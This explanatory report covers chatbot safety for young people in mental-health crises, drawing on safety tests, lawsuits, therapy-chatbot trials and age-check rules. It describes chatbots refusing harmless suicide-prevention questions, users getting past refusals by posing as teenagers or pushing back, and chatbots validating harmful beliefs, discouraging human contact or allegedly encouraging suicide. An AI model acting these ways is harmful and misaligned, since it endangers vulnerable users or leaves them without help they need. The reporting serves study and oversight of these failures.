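Chatbots generally refuse openly harmful requests, but users can sometimes get around a refusal by giving a different reason for asking. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, got around ChatGPT's refusals this way in 2025 while posing as 13-year-olds. The Jed Foundation's *When AI Hurts the Youth It Claims to Help* reports that more than half of the group's 1,200 prompts produced harmful content, while Zuromski and colleagues put the share at 44%. Both figures are high, but the group chose its prompts to expose weaknesses, and the version of ChatGPT it tested is now out of date.

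Users can still get past the limits of some newer models by persisting. In SAFE-Teen, failure rates on mental health diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by about 10 to 12 percentage points when the simulated teenager pushed back against a limit.

A chatbot can also be too cautious. Zuromski and colleagues describe chatbots that refused to answer harmless questions about suicide. They also describe a study in which only 4% of replies contained evidence-based prevention content. If a teenager asks what to do about a friend who seems suicidal and the chatbot refuses to answer, they may not ask anyone else.

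A warm reply to someone in crisis isn't necessarily a safe one. When researchers asked chatbots to judge possible replies to people with suicidal thoughts, the chatbots overrated the warm ones, even where suicide experts considered them inappropriate. According to GeekWire, GPT-5.2 was the best of three models at avoiding harm in a benchmark by the startup mpathic, but evaluators thought it wasn't always proactive enough.

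### Getting the person to human help

Chatbots often fail to refer a user to another person once the user has said no. Mock and colleagues found that some models identified a risk but skipped or delayed a required step, almost always because the teenager had already refused it. A counselor would probably respond to the refusal by asking what was putting the teenager off and suggesting someone else.

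Zuromski and colleagues describe a test of 29 chatbots in which most offered emergency resources but often got the contact information wrong. Users may not call even when the number is correct. In interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots during a crisis, none reported calling a crisis line the chatbot had recommended, and some found the referral distressing.

Staff at Crisis Text Line, which provides human counselors by text, wrote the review, so they have a professional interest in better referrals. Their proposal is still sensible. A chatbot could connect the user directly to a counselor, and the user would only have to agree. Researchers have not yet tested whether more teenagers would accept help this way.

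### Staying safe late in a conversation

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025, on the day Adam Raine's parents sued it, that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) supports this concern. The study ran 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges between nine models and simulated users with conditions such as depression, psychosis and mania. Concerning behavior increased as the conversations went on, most steeply when the simulated users had psychosis or mania.

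Conversation length may not be the only cause. The simulated users had instructions to draw out a failure, so they may have pushed harder with each message. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one. Replies were less concerning for at least the next five exchanges, which suggests that a chatbot's bad reply makes its next one worse.

Newer models were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. On a scale where 1 means no concern and 10 means clear harm, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 and GPT-5 averaged 3.02. Anthropic's models both simulated the users and graded the replies, which could have favored Claude, but Claude scored only 1.9 when an OpenAI model did both.

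Ten exchanges is short compared with months of nightly use. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) describes a study of longer conversations, which inserted statements that did or did not express suicidal thoughts into real therapy transcripts after as many as 200 turns. But testing with therapy transcripts doesn't show how a chatbot responds when it has stored months of notes about someone.

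### Companion apps and general-purpose chatbots

Companion apps have done much worse than general-purpose chatbots in direct comparisons. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 companion apps and 10 general-purpose chatbots. In separate conversations, a researcher posed as a teenager who had suicidal thoughts, had been sexually assaulted or had a substance problem. Two pediatricians graded the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had written the replies.

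The general-purpose chatbots' responses were judged appropriate in 83.3% of conversations, compared with 22.2% for the companion apps. General-purpose chatbots referred the teenager to specific help in 73.3% of conversations, and companion apps did so in 11.1%. The general-purpose chatbots' responses were also more often empathetic, at 93.3% compared with 42.2%.

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test and found a similar gap, but with one general-purpose chatbot as an exception. Their paper, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, from Singapore's media regulator and the research organization FAR.AI, covers 960 conversations of 20 turns, held through the products' public interfaces. The simulated users ranged from teenagers to an elderly widow and had either suicidal thoughts or a suicide plan. GPT-5.4 flagged harmful behavior by the chatbots, such as validating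 harmful beliefs or discouraging human contact. The table gives the share of each product's 120 conversations that had at least five flags.

| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
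| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The difference between Claude and GPT-5.5 is eight conversations and could easily be due to chance. Both had at least one flag in nearly half of their conversations. Grok recognized the crisis in 85.0% of conversations but behaved almost as badly as the companion apps, so its main problem was how it responded once it had.

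The products diverged further when the user had a suicide plan. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 23.3% with suicidal thoughts to 10.0% with a plan, while Grok's rose from 65.0% to 100%. Replika's average number of flags rose from 6 to 18. GPT-5.5 apparently became more careful as the danger became more explicit.

The category "substituting professional care" is less well supported than the others. Only four of the six experts who reviewed the definitions agreed with this one, and the researchers revised their definitions after the review. In companion apps, this behavior increased more than any other between the two stages. But the gap between the products is too wide for one disputed category to explain.

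General-purpose chatbots also vary widely in how often they fail in tests with simulated teenagers. In SAFE-Teen, failure rates ran from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash without the safety instruction, and from 7.5% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash with it. SAFE-Teen counted a model as failing a criterion in a given situation if it failed in any version of the conversation, so a teenager having one conversation would meet fewer failures than these figures suggest. The researchers connected to the models directly, so the results leave out any protections added by the ChatGPT or Gemini app.

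### How far to trust the graders

Software graded most of these conversations, because clinicians couldn't read tens of thousands of them. How well this works depends partly on how much clinicians agree with each other. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations* describes a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because some put safety first while others gave more weight to keeping the person engaged or to cultural context.

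A detailed scoring guide helps raters agree. Bentley and colleagues had six clinicians rate 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The clinicians' agreement was 0.77, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Software that scored the conversations agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81. The clinicians all worked for one company, Spring Health, and had trained together on the guide, so outsiders might agree less.

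Researchers checked the software's grades less thoroughly in the newer tests. In SAFE-Teen, clinicians reviewed 30 conversations, and the software's agreement with their majority was 0.66 on the 58 judgments where a criterion applied. In the Singapore study, experts reviewed the definitions but not the software's grades. A fair amount of grading error should not erase large differences, like the one between Replika and Claude, but it may change the rankings of models with similar scores.

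The use of simulated users is another weakness. Clinicians judged SAFE-Teen's simulated teenagers realistic, but no real teenagers assessed them. Zuromski and colleagues found no evaluation that had examined real conversations between young people and chatbots.

### OpenAI's estimate of users at risk

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Bentley and colleagues put this at roughly 1.2 million people. If the rate held, the number would have grown to about 1.35 million by February 2026 as ChatGPT gained users. OpenAI estimated the same share for heightened emotional attachment, but this is a separate measure, and some people may belong to both groups.

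Classification errors can distort this estimate as easily as the attachment estimate. It also covers only explicit signs, so it would probably not include the boy who gave away his guitar.

OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI wrote both the standards and the test. Applying the remaining 9% to 1.2 million people would overstate the number who get a bad reply, because OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty. Independent tests support the claim that its models have improved. GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o in the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, and GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest failure rate in SAFE-Teen without the safety instruction.

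### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its founders and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleges that the company designed its characters to make children attached to them, and that the app discussed suicide with her son without directing him to his family or professional help.

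Character Technologies denied responsibility and argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected what its chatbot wrote. In May 2025, the judge allowed most of the claims to continue and declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The ruling doesn't establish what happened, because a judge at this stage assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they could support a case.

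In January 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, which ends a dispute without a finding of fault. In October, Character Technologies went bankrupt after serious revenue problems and several lawsuits over the deaths of minors, according to Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). A group of states then asked for protections for children and consumers in the bankruptcy, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers* (2026).

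### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. Their claims include wrongful death, negligence and defective design, according to MLex's *OpenAI*. As reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege that ChatGPT became his confidant and that OpenAI could have stopped the dangerous conversations but didn't. They also allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in them.

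OpenAI denies causing his death. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk before he used it, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. Both sides could be right about the messages, since conversations in the Singapore study often contained both protective and harmful replies. Repeated referrals to help wouldn't cancel out a reply that made things worse.

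Zuromski and colleagues recount the allegations about Adam's conversations as fact, but their source is the foundation named after him. The transcripts can show what ChatGPT wrote, but whether the chatbot caused his death and whether OpenAI is legally responsible are separate questions for the court.

In February 2026, a judge coordinated 12 lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco and paused them until a trial judge was assigned (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The Raine family had opposed coordination, which lets one court handle shared questions before trial. Each family still has to prove its own case. The suits concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired.

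By December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son died, brought one of the newest. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, he said ChatGPT had made his son believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. KQED reported on December 1 that the families did not yet know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

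According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI separately on October 14, accusing it of various illegal activities.

### Why individual cases cannot give a rate of harm

Lawsuits can't establish the rate of harm because they provide neither the number of people harmed nor the number exposed. Families sue when they find the transcripts, suspect the chatbot and can get a lawyer. Other families may never learn that the person used a chatbot.

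About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 81,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. The fact that someone used ChatGPT shortly before their death is therefore weak evidence that it caused the death. A transcript in which ChatGPT encouraged the suicide is much stronger evidence of a dangerous failure, but a transcript can't show how common such failures are.

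Counting lawsuits also misses the people chatbots helped, because they don't appear in court records. Zuromski and colleagues cite a study in which 3% of adult students who used an AI companion said it had prevented them from attempting suicide, though the students can't know what would otherwise have happened.

Surveys come closer to measuring how often harmful replies occur. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, in which 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% that one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. These figures seem high given how well current general-purpose chatbots handle explicit statements. They may reflect companion apps, older models or respondents' loose understanding of "encouraged", but we would need the transcripts to know which.

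Researchers would have to follow young people over time to find out whether chatbots raise or lower suicide risk. Zuromski and colleagues suggest starting with teenagers who have been treated in a hospital for suicidal thoughts, asking them several times a day about their mood and whom they had turned to, and matching the answers to chat transcripts they agree to share. They found no study that had done this.

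## Whether chatbots can fill gaps in access to support

More than four in ten American adolescents who have a major depressive episode get no treatment for it. In 2025, 57.7% received some treatment, as did 50.9% of adults with any mental illness. AMJ's *Youth Substance Use Declines in National Survey* reports these figures from an annual national survey by SAMHSA (2026), the federal agency for mental health and addiction.

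The Jed Foundation's *New Data on Teen and Young Adult Mental Health* reports from the same survey that about 15% of people aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode in the past year, down from 21% in 2021. KFF's *5 Key Facts on Adolescent Mental Health and Substance Use Disorders* puts the number who had one at 3.8 million in 2024, when the rate was also 15%. At the 2025 treatment rate, about 1.6 million of those 3.8 million would have gone without care.

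College students report a similar gap. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of more than 80,000 American students in which 76% said they needed help with emotional or mental health problems. Only 38% had received support from a health professional in the past year, so at least half of those who said they needed help had not.

People in the SAMHSA survey often said they went without care because of cost, lack of time, stigma, not knowing how to get it, or a belief that they should manage on their own. A free chatbot avoids most of these obstacles, since a student can open ChatGPT at midnight without paying, booking or telling anyone. Students may also overestimate the stigma. In the student survey, 7% said they would judge a peer for seeking help, but 41% thought other people would judge them.

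Those who do ask for care may have to wait. Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, studied 46 patients referred for talking therapy through Britain's National Health Service (NHS) in London. They spent an average of 71 days on the waiting list, and the longest wait was 208 days. Poorer countries may have very few professionals to provide care. Mexico has one psychiatrist for every 100,000 people, compared with 16 in the United States, according to Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*.

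### Who turns to a chatbot, and whether they also have care

In RAND's survey of people aged 12 to 21, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice and 19.8% had received counseling from a professional. KPRC Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026) reports that the researchers warn against comparing the two figures directly. Someone who had asked ChatGPT just once how to calm down before an exam would count in the first group. The totals also don't show how much the two groups overlap.

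Many young people seem to turn to chatbots because they can't reach a person. The research company Surgo Health surveyed 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 in October and November 2025, according to MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*. The Jed Foundation's *AI Can Be A Bridge To Care* reports that those who hadn't known they could get professional help, or who had asked their caregivers for help and not been supported, were two to three times as likely to have used AI for their mental health. Among those who had used it, 65% said they had nobody they trusted to confide in, and about a third had no other support.

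These percentages come from a small group. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) reports that 12% of young people with mental health struggles had used AI for support. Even 12% of the whole sample would be about 160 people, so the 65% could be off by seven points or more.

RAND's data seem to suggest the opposite. McBain and colleagues found that the odds of having asked a chatbot were 1.89 times as high among young people who had spoken with a physician about their mental health in the past six months as among those who had not.

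Both findings can be true because RAND compared all young people, while Surgo's 12% covers only those who were struggling. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 young people, 300 are struggling. Of the struggling group, 100 have talked to a doctor, and 30 of them have asked a chatbot for advice. The other 200 haven't talked to a doctor, and 80 of them have asked a chatbot. The remaining 700 young people aren't struggling and haven't talked to a doctor, but 70 of them once asked a chatbot about a stressful day.

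Chatbot use is then 30% among those who saw a doctor and 17% among everyone else (150 of 900), which is close to RAND's result. But among young people who are struggling, those who didn't see a doctor use chatbots more, at 40%. This example is made up, but it shows why RAND's finding doesn't prove that chatbots mainly supplement care. Talking to a physician also isn't the same as getting treatment, and a young person who does so may only be put on a waiting list.

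In a study of 675 students at two American colleges, the odds of using AI for mental health were 2.21 times as high among those who had ever had therapy, but being in therapy at the time made no clear difference, according to Neuroscience News' *Young People Turn to AI for Mental Health Support*. Some students may turn to ChatGPT after their sessions run out. Others may be used to talking about their feelings, or have had worse problems to begin with. The odds were also higher among students with severe depression (2.49 times) or suicidality (1.97 times).

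The strongest predictor by far was frequent use of AI for other things, which multiplied the odds by 11 to 13. Part of this link is automatic, because students who never use AI can't use it for mental health. Still, it suggests that many students confide in ChatGPT partly because they already use it, whether or not they could see a counselor. Cindy Liu of Mass General Brigham, who led the study, worries that these tools could replace human support, but a one-time survey can't show whether they do.

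A chatbot replaces care only if the user would otherwise have received it. For example, a boy who doesn't know his school has a counselor isn't giving up counseling when he writes to ChatGPT.

### An experiment on whether an app keeps people from therapy

Angelucci and colleagues tested whether people with a chatbot give up care they would otherwise have had. In 2025 they recruited 1,964 Mexican women aged 18 to 50 with limited incomes and at least mild psychological distress. A random half got free access to Mindsurf, an app with a mood diary, guided exercises and a chatbot trained in cognitive behavioral therapy. The other half got access only after six months.

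Over the six months, access to the app raised the share of women who had attended a therapy session in the previous 30 days by 5.2 percentage points, or 35%, which implies a rise from about 15% to 20%. The difference grew from 3 points after one month to 8 points after six. It was concentrated among women who were moderately or severely distressed at the start, for whom a delay in treatment would matter most.

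Access to the app also improved mental health by 0.29 standard deviations on average. Among the women with the app, 50% had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of those without it. Severe depression was also less common among women with the app. The extra therapy explained at most 5% of the improvement. Angelucci and colleagues think that milder symptoms made it easier to find a therapist and keep appointments, though their experiment didn't test this directly.

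The share of women who opened the app fell from 82% in the first week to 36% in the eighth and 10% in the twenty-sixth, but the benefits lasted. When the researchers gave a random half of the app users three more months of access, these women used it more but felt no better for it. They may already have learned what they needed, such as a breathing exercise or a regular bedtime. A companion app that earns money from nightly conversations has much less reason to teach people to manage without it.

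The result is good evidence that a mental health app doesn't have to displace therapy, but weaker evidence about teenagers or ChatGPT. The women had chosen to sign up for digital help, their average age was 38, and 31% had seen a therapist in the previous year. A fourteen-year-old who feels a little better may still need a parent to find a therapist, pay for the sessions and drive them there.

### How therapy chatbots compare with a waiting list and with people

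The best-known trial of a therapy chatbot built on a large language model tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College have been developing since 2019. It enrolled 210 people with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). For four weeks, 106 of them could use Therabot as much as they liked, and the other 104 had no access.

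Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by 51% on average among Therabot users with depression. Some of them would probably have improved anyway, but Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot users improved more than the group that had no access.

People who used Therabot did better than those on a waiting list, which shows that a chatbot is better than nothing for people who want help. The trial can't show whether it is as good as a therapist, because no participants saw one for comparison. Participants said they trusted Therabot about as much as they would a professional, but their trust doesn't show how much they recovered.

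The six-week student study that De Freitas described also used a waiting list. Cachia and colleagues gave some of 486 students at three American institutions access to the Flourish app and asked them to use it at least twice a week. Its chatbot, Sunnie, suggests activities such as journaling or paying someone a compliment. By the end, the app's users reported more positive feelings than the other students, by 0.33 standard deviations. Loneliness fell in both groups, but faster among the app's users.

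Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly. Flourish may help students who are coping reasonably well feel a bit better, but the trial does not support offering it as a treatment for depression. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and De Freitas holds shares in the company.

*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial in Israel that did include a treatment led by people. The trial assigned 977 distressed university students to a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. The table gives average scores before and after the 12 weeks. Higher scores mean worse symptoms.

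| Group | Anxiety (0–21) | Depression (0–27) |
|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 → 6.31 | 7.64 → 6.72 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 → 8.65 | 8.15 → 7.88 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 → 8.66 | 7.91 → 8.90 |

Kai did clearly better than group therapy on anxiety, but group therapy did no better than the waiting list on that measure, and students in both of those groups became more anxious. Group therapy did help with depression, and there the difference between it and Kai was not statistically significant by the researchers' standard. Neither result shows how Kai compares with weekly sessions with an individual therapist.

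About a third of the students had also dropped out by the three-month follow-up, so the lasting benefits are less certain. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, reports nearly identical results for 995 students. The design and most of the numbers match so closely that this is probably the same trial and shouldn't count as a second success.

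The London study tested a chatbot where it seems most useful, during the wait for a therapist. Meinert and colleagues gave some patients Wysa, an app that combines a chatbot with prewritten exercises, while everyone still received normal NHS care. Over 12 weeks, depression scores fell by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it.

The result looks like no effect, but only 46 people finished the study, and the researchers had wanted 480 to take part. The confidence interval runs from about 3 points better to 3 points worse, so it doesn't rule out a difference of 2 points, which would matter to patients. Of 625 patients invited, 99 agreed to take part, so people on a waiting list aren't necessarily eager to join a study of an app.

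Participants in these trials were adults or college students. No trial from 2026 seems to have tested a therapy chatbot built on a large language model with people under 18. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review covering adolescents and young adults together, found that chatbots helped overall. Results were most consistent for chatbots that choose among prewritten replies and varied more for those that generate their own text. A school that wants to offer fourteen-year-olds a newer chatbot therefore has little direct evidence to rely on.

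### Why these results do not carry over to ChatGPT

In Surgo's survey, 69% of the young people who used AI for their mental health relied on tools not designed for that purpose. The trials of Therabot, Flourish and Kai provide little evidence about such tools, because they tested more than a conversation. Mindsurf confines its chatbot to mental health, and professionals review some of the chats. Kai includes exercises and daily mood checks, and licensed clinicians review messages its software flags as signs of acute distress.

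The researchers also screened participants. The Israeli trial excluded students with severe psychiatric disorders, and the London study excluded patients with suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT has no such screening, and its conversations can turn to any subject. The Therabot researchers wrote that companion chatbots are "not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms".

In a small trial, however, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared a therapy chatbot called ChatMind with ordinary ChatGPT and with no chatbot. After three weeks, both chatbots had reduced scores on the main depression questionnaire by a little under half a standard deviation compared with no chatbot, with no significant difference between the two. People were more likely to finish their sessions with ChatGPT (62%)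 than with ChatMind (39%).

This could mean that the specialized design adds nothing, but the trial was too small to establish that. With 44 people using ChatMind and 60 using ChatGPT, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.56 standard deviations or more. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression.

Kuta and colleagues also gave the ChatGPT users an unusual routine, telling them to talk about their problems three times a week for at least ten minutes, as if to a therapy chatbot. Some of the benefit may have come from that routine. In the much larger French trial, daily personal conversations with general-purpose chatbots left people lonelier. That result deserves more weight, although the participants hadn't come looking for help. ChatGPT may help someone who brings it a specific problem for a few weeks, but it would take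 a larger trial to know.

### Some help now or better help later

One argument for chatbots is that they could reach people who would otherwise get no support. Mindsurf costs about $1 per user per month at scale, while Angelucci and colleagues assume therapy in Mexico costs $100 a month. More than a third of Mindsurf sessions began between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m., when hardly any therapists are working. If a chatbot can safely provide even a fraction of the benefit of therapy, it seems wrong to withhold it from people who can't get therapy.

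The argument against using chatbots to fill gaps in support is that the relief they provide can remove the reason to seek help. Suppose a boy who has panic attacks decides on Sunday night to tell his mother, but he opens ChatGPT first and it calms him down. On Monday he feels fine and says nothing. If this happens every week until spring, he still won't have seen anyone who can treat panic attacks. Chatbots also handle some crises badly.

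Some young people describe this kind of short-lived relief. One of Surgo's participants said talking to AI "felt like putting a band-aid on a giant gash". Half of those who had used it for their mental health felt neutral or negative about the support, and a third wished they hadn't used it. Those who relied on AI alone were more often dissatisfied than those who also had professional support, though they may have been struggling more to begin with.

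Users in RAND's survey gave much more positive answers than those in Surgo's, but the answer options explain some of the difference. In RAND's survey, 67% chose "somewhat helpful" and 25% "very helpful", according to KPRC Click2Houston. Someone with mixed feelings could easily pick "somewhat helpful" in that survey and "neutral" in Surgo's.

The two arguments concern different people, so a chatbot can help one group and harm another. Of 100 adolescents with depression, 58 would get treatment at the 2025 rate and 42 would not. For illustration, we assume that treatment improves symptoms by 0.5 standard deviations, which is within the range that Angelucci and colleagues cite for cognitive behavioral therapy, and that a chatbot alone improves them by 0.1.

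The 42 without treatment gain 0.1 each, or 4.2 in total. Each adolescent who settles for the chatbot instead of treatment loses 0.4. The group as a whole therefore ends up worse off if 11 or more of the 58 do so:

11 × 0.4 = 4.4, which is more than 42 × 0.1 = 4.2.

If the chatbot doesn't help the 42, it does more harm than good overall as soon as a single adolescent skips treatment because of it. If it leads some of them to a therapist, as Mindsurf apparently did, both groups can gain. The calculation leaves out rare but terrible outcomes such as suicide and assumes that treatment is good, but it shows why the share of people who put off care matters as much as how well the chatbot works.

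A trial could measure that share. Researchers could recruit young people who have a clear need but haven't started treatment and randomly offer them a general-purpose chatbot, a therapy chatbot or a few conversations with a trained person. A fourth group would carry on as usual. Everyone would keep their place on any waiting list. Researchers would mainly compare how soon each person first saw a professional, using appointment records, and how they were doing a year later.

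Such a trial would need roughly 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 58% to 53% in the share who start treatment. Researchers couldn't stop the last group from using ChatGPT on their own, which would make any effect look smaller. The London team had trouble finding even 76 participants, which suggests that recruiting through clinics alone would fail. Mindsurf's researchers found almost 2,000 in about two months by advertising on Facebook and Instagram.

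If young people who had the general-purpose chatbot started treatment as soon as the others and felt no worse after a year, there would be much less reason to worry that chatbots delay treatment. A delay of months would be hard to justify, even if the young people who had the chatbot were highly satisfied with it.

### Getting from a chatbot to a person

MindSite News reports that in 41% of cases in Surgo's survey, the chatbot never suggested professional help. This is the easiest failure to fix, particularly for the young people who didn't know that help was available. But a suggestion or a link may not achieve much. Mindsurf offered to connect users with online therapists they would have to pay, and only four women in the trial used the option. Many more went to therapy that they found some other way.

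Some chatbot services involve staff without waiting for the user to ask. Kai's clinicians can contact a student after reading a flagged message. Wysa sends patients' depression and anxiety scores to their NHS record and can alert staff automatically. A therapist can then see whether a patient got worse while on the waiting list. For this to work, users need to know who will read what they write, since privacy is one of the things that attracts teenagers to chatbots.

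General-purpose chatbots have no patient record to write to, but they could do more than display a phone number. If a girl tells ChatGPT that she has felt hopeless for a month, it could ask whom she would find easiest to tell, help her write a two-line message to the school counselor, and ask the following week whether she sent it. A researcher interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (2026) encourages parents and doctors to ask young people about their use of AI, because the answer may reveal an unnoticed mental health problem.

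All of this depends on a person being available to take over from the chatbot. If a chatbot persuades a thousand more teenagers in one city to ask for therapy, the waiting list will grow unless the city also hires more therapists.

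## Where companies, professional bodies and laws set limits

Starting January 1, 2027, New York will bar companies from offering minors a chatbot that flatters them, claims to have a relationship with them or pretends to be human. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on October 28, 2026. Most other limits on companion and emotional support chatbots also concern minors, and several followed the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths.

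A limit helps only if the company knows which users it covers and the software applies it in real conversations. The most detailed check is Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, which tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI added new protections for teenagers in August 2026. According to the New York State Senate, the nonprofit helped develop the New York law, so it isn't neutral. But it describes its methods in detail and reports both successes and failures.

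### Closing a product to minors

Character.AI set one of the strictest limits when it announced in October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats with its characters by November 25 (Fortune, 2025). Before then, it would limit their chats to two hours a day and lower that limit as the date approached. The company said it was working on other activities for them, such as making videos and stories with the characters.

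Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, noted that Character.AI had previously relied on users to enter their own date of birth, and that they could easily give a false one. The company's new system combined its own age checks with tools from other firms, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Child safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the checks would work.

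The company was bankrupt less than a year later. A company can drop a limit it set for itself, and so can whoever buys its product.

Other companies set different limits. Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude, while OpenAI lets anyone aged 13 or over use ChatGPT. In 2025, Google began opening Gemini to children under 13 through accounts their parents manage. Meta announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready, but it kept its general assistant open to them. xAI's Grok offers companions alongside its general-purpose chatbot, and Common Sense Media (2026) found that Grok was poor at identifying users under 18.

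### Finding out who is under 18

Age assurance means any method of checking or estimating a user's age. Asking for a date of birth is the simplest method and the easiest to defeat. A government ID is harder to fake, but requiring one means people have to identify themselves before they can talk about something private.

In January 2026, OpenAI began predicting users' ages from their behavior to avoid asking everyone for an ID, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). Its software looks at signals such as the general topics someone discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long they have had the account. If these suggest the user is a minor, OpenAI moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens, which has extra protections.

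An adult whom ChatGPT mistakenly treats as under 18 can confirm their age by sending a live selfie or a photo of an ID to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* states that Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate.

Any system that tries to identify minors' accounts has to trade missing some minors against wrongly flagging some adults. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and the software flags 80 of them along with 5% of the adults. It then flags 125 accounts, of which 45 belong to adults. If the company lowers the threshold to flag 95 of the minors, and this raises the share of adults flagged to 15%, the software flags 135 adults, more than the number of minors it flags.

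In Common Sense Media's test, the software failed to identify minors even when the signs were obvious. Testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then wrote about 1,000 prompts over seven days about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They also told ChatGPT they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

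The software may need more than a week of activity to produce a result, so the test doesn't show that it never works. Still, a 13-year-old can have a lot of conversations in that time. A parent who sees ChatGPT address their child as a 13-year-old might also assume that the protections are on.

Predicting age also reduces privacy, because the software has to analyze how people use ChatGPT and what they talk about. People can avoid this only by verifying their age with a selfie or ID through Persona, if their account offers that option. OpenAI then stops predicting their age. OpenAI has written that it puts teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict.

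The New York law tries to limit how much privacy users lose to age checks. Companies must offer several ways to check age, including at least one that doesn't require a government ID, and must delete the data afterwards, LaCasse reports for an association of privacy professionals in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Companies also can't avoid the law by not asking users' ages, because it bars the listed features for anyone whose age they haven't checked, as well as for known minors, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026).

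Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Replika €5 million in 2025, partly because the app had no working age check. Australian industry codes registered that year require companion chatbots to keep sexual content and material encouraging self-harm away from children.

### The argument over barring minors

Common Sense Media advises that nobody under 18 use companion apps. It also rates ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for minors and wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it is safe.

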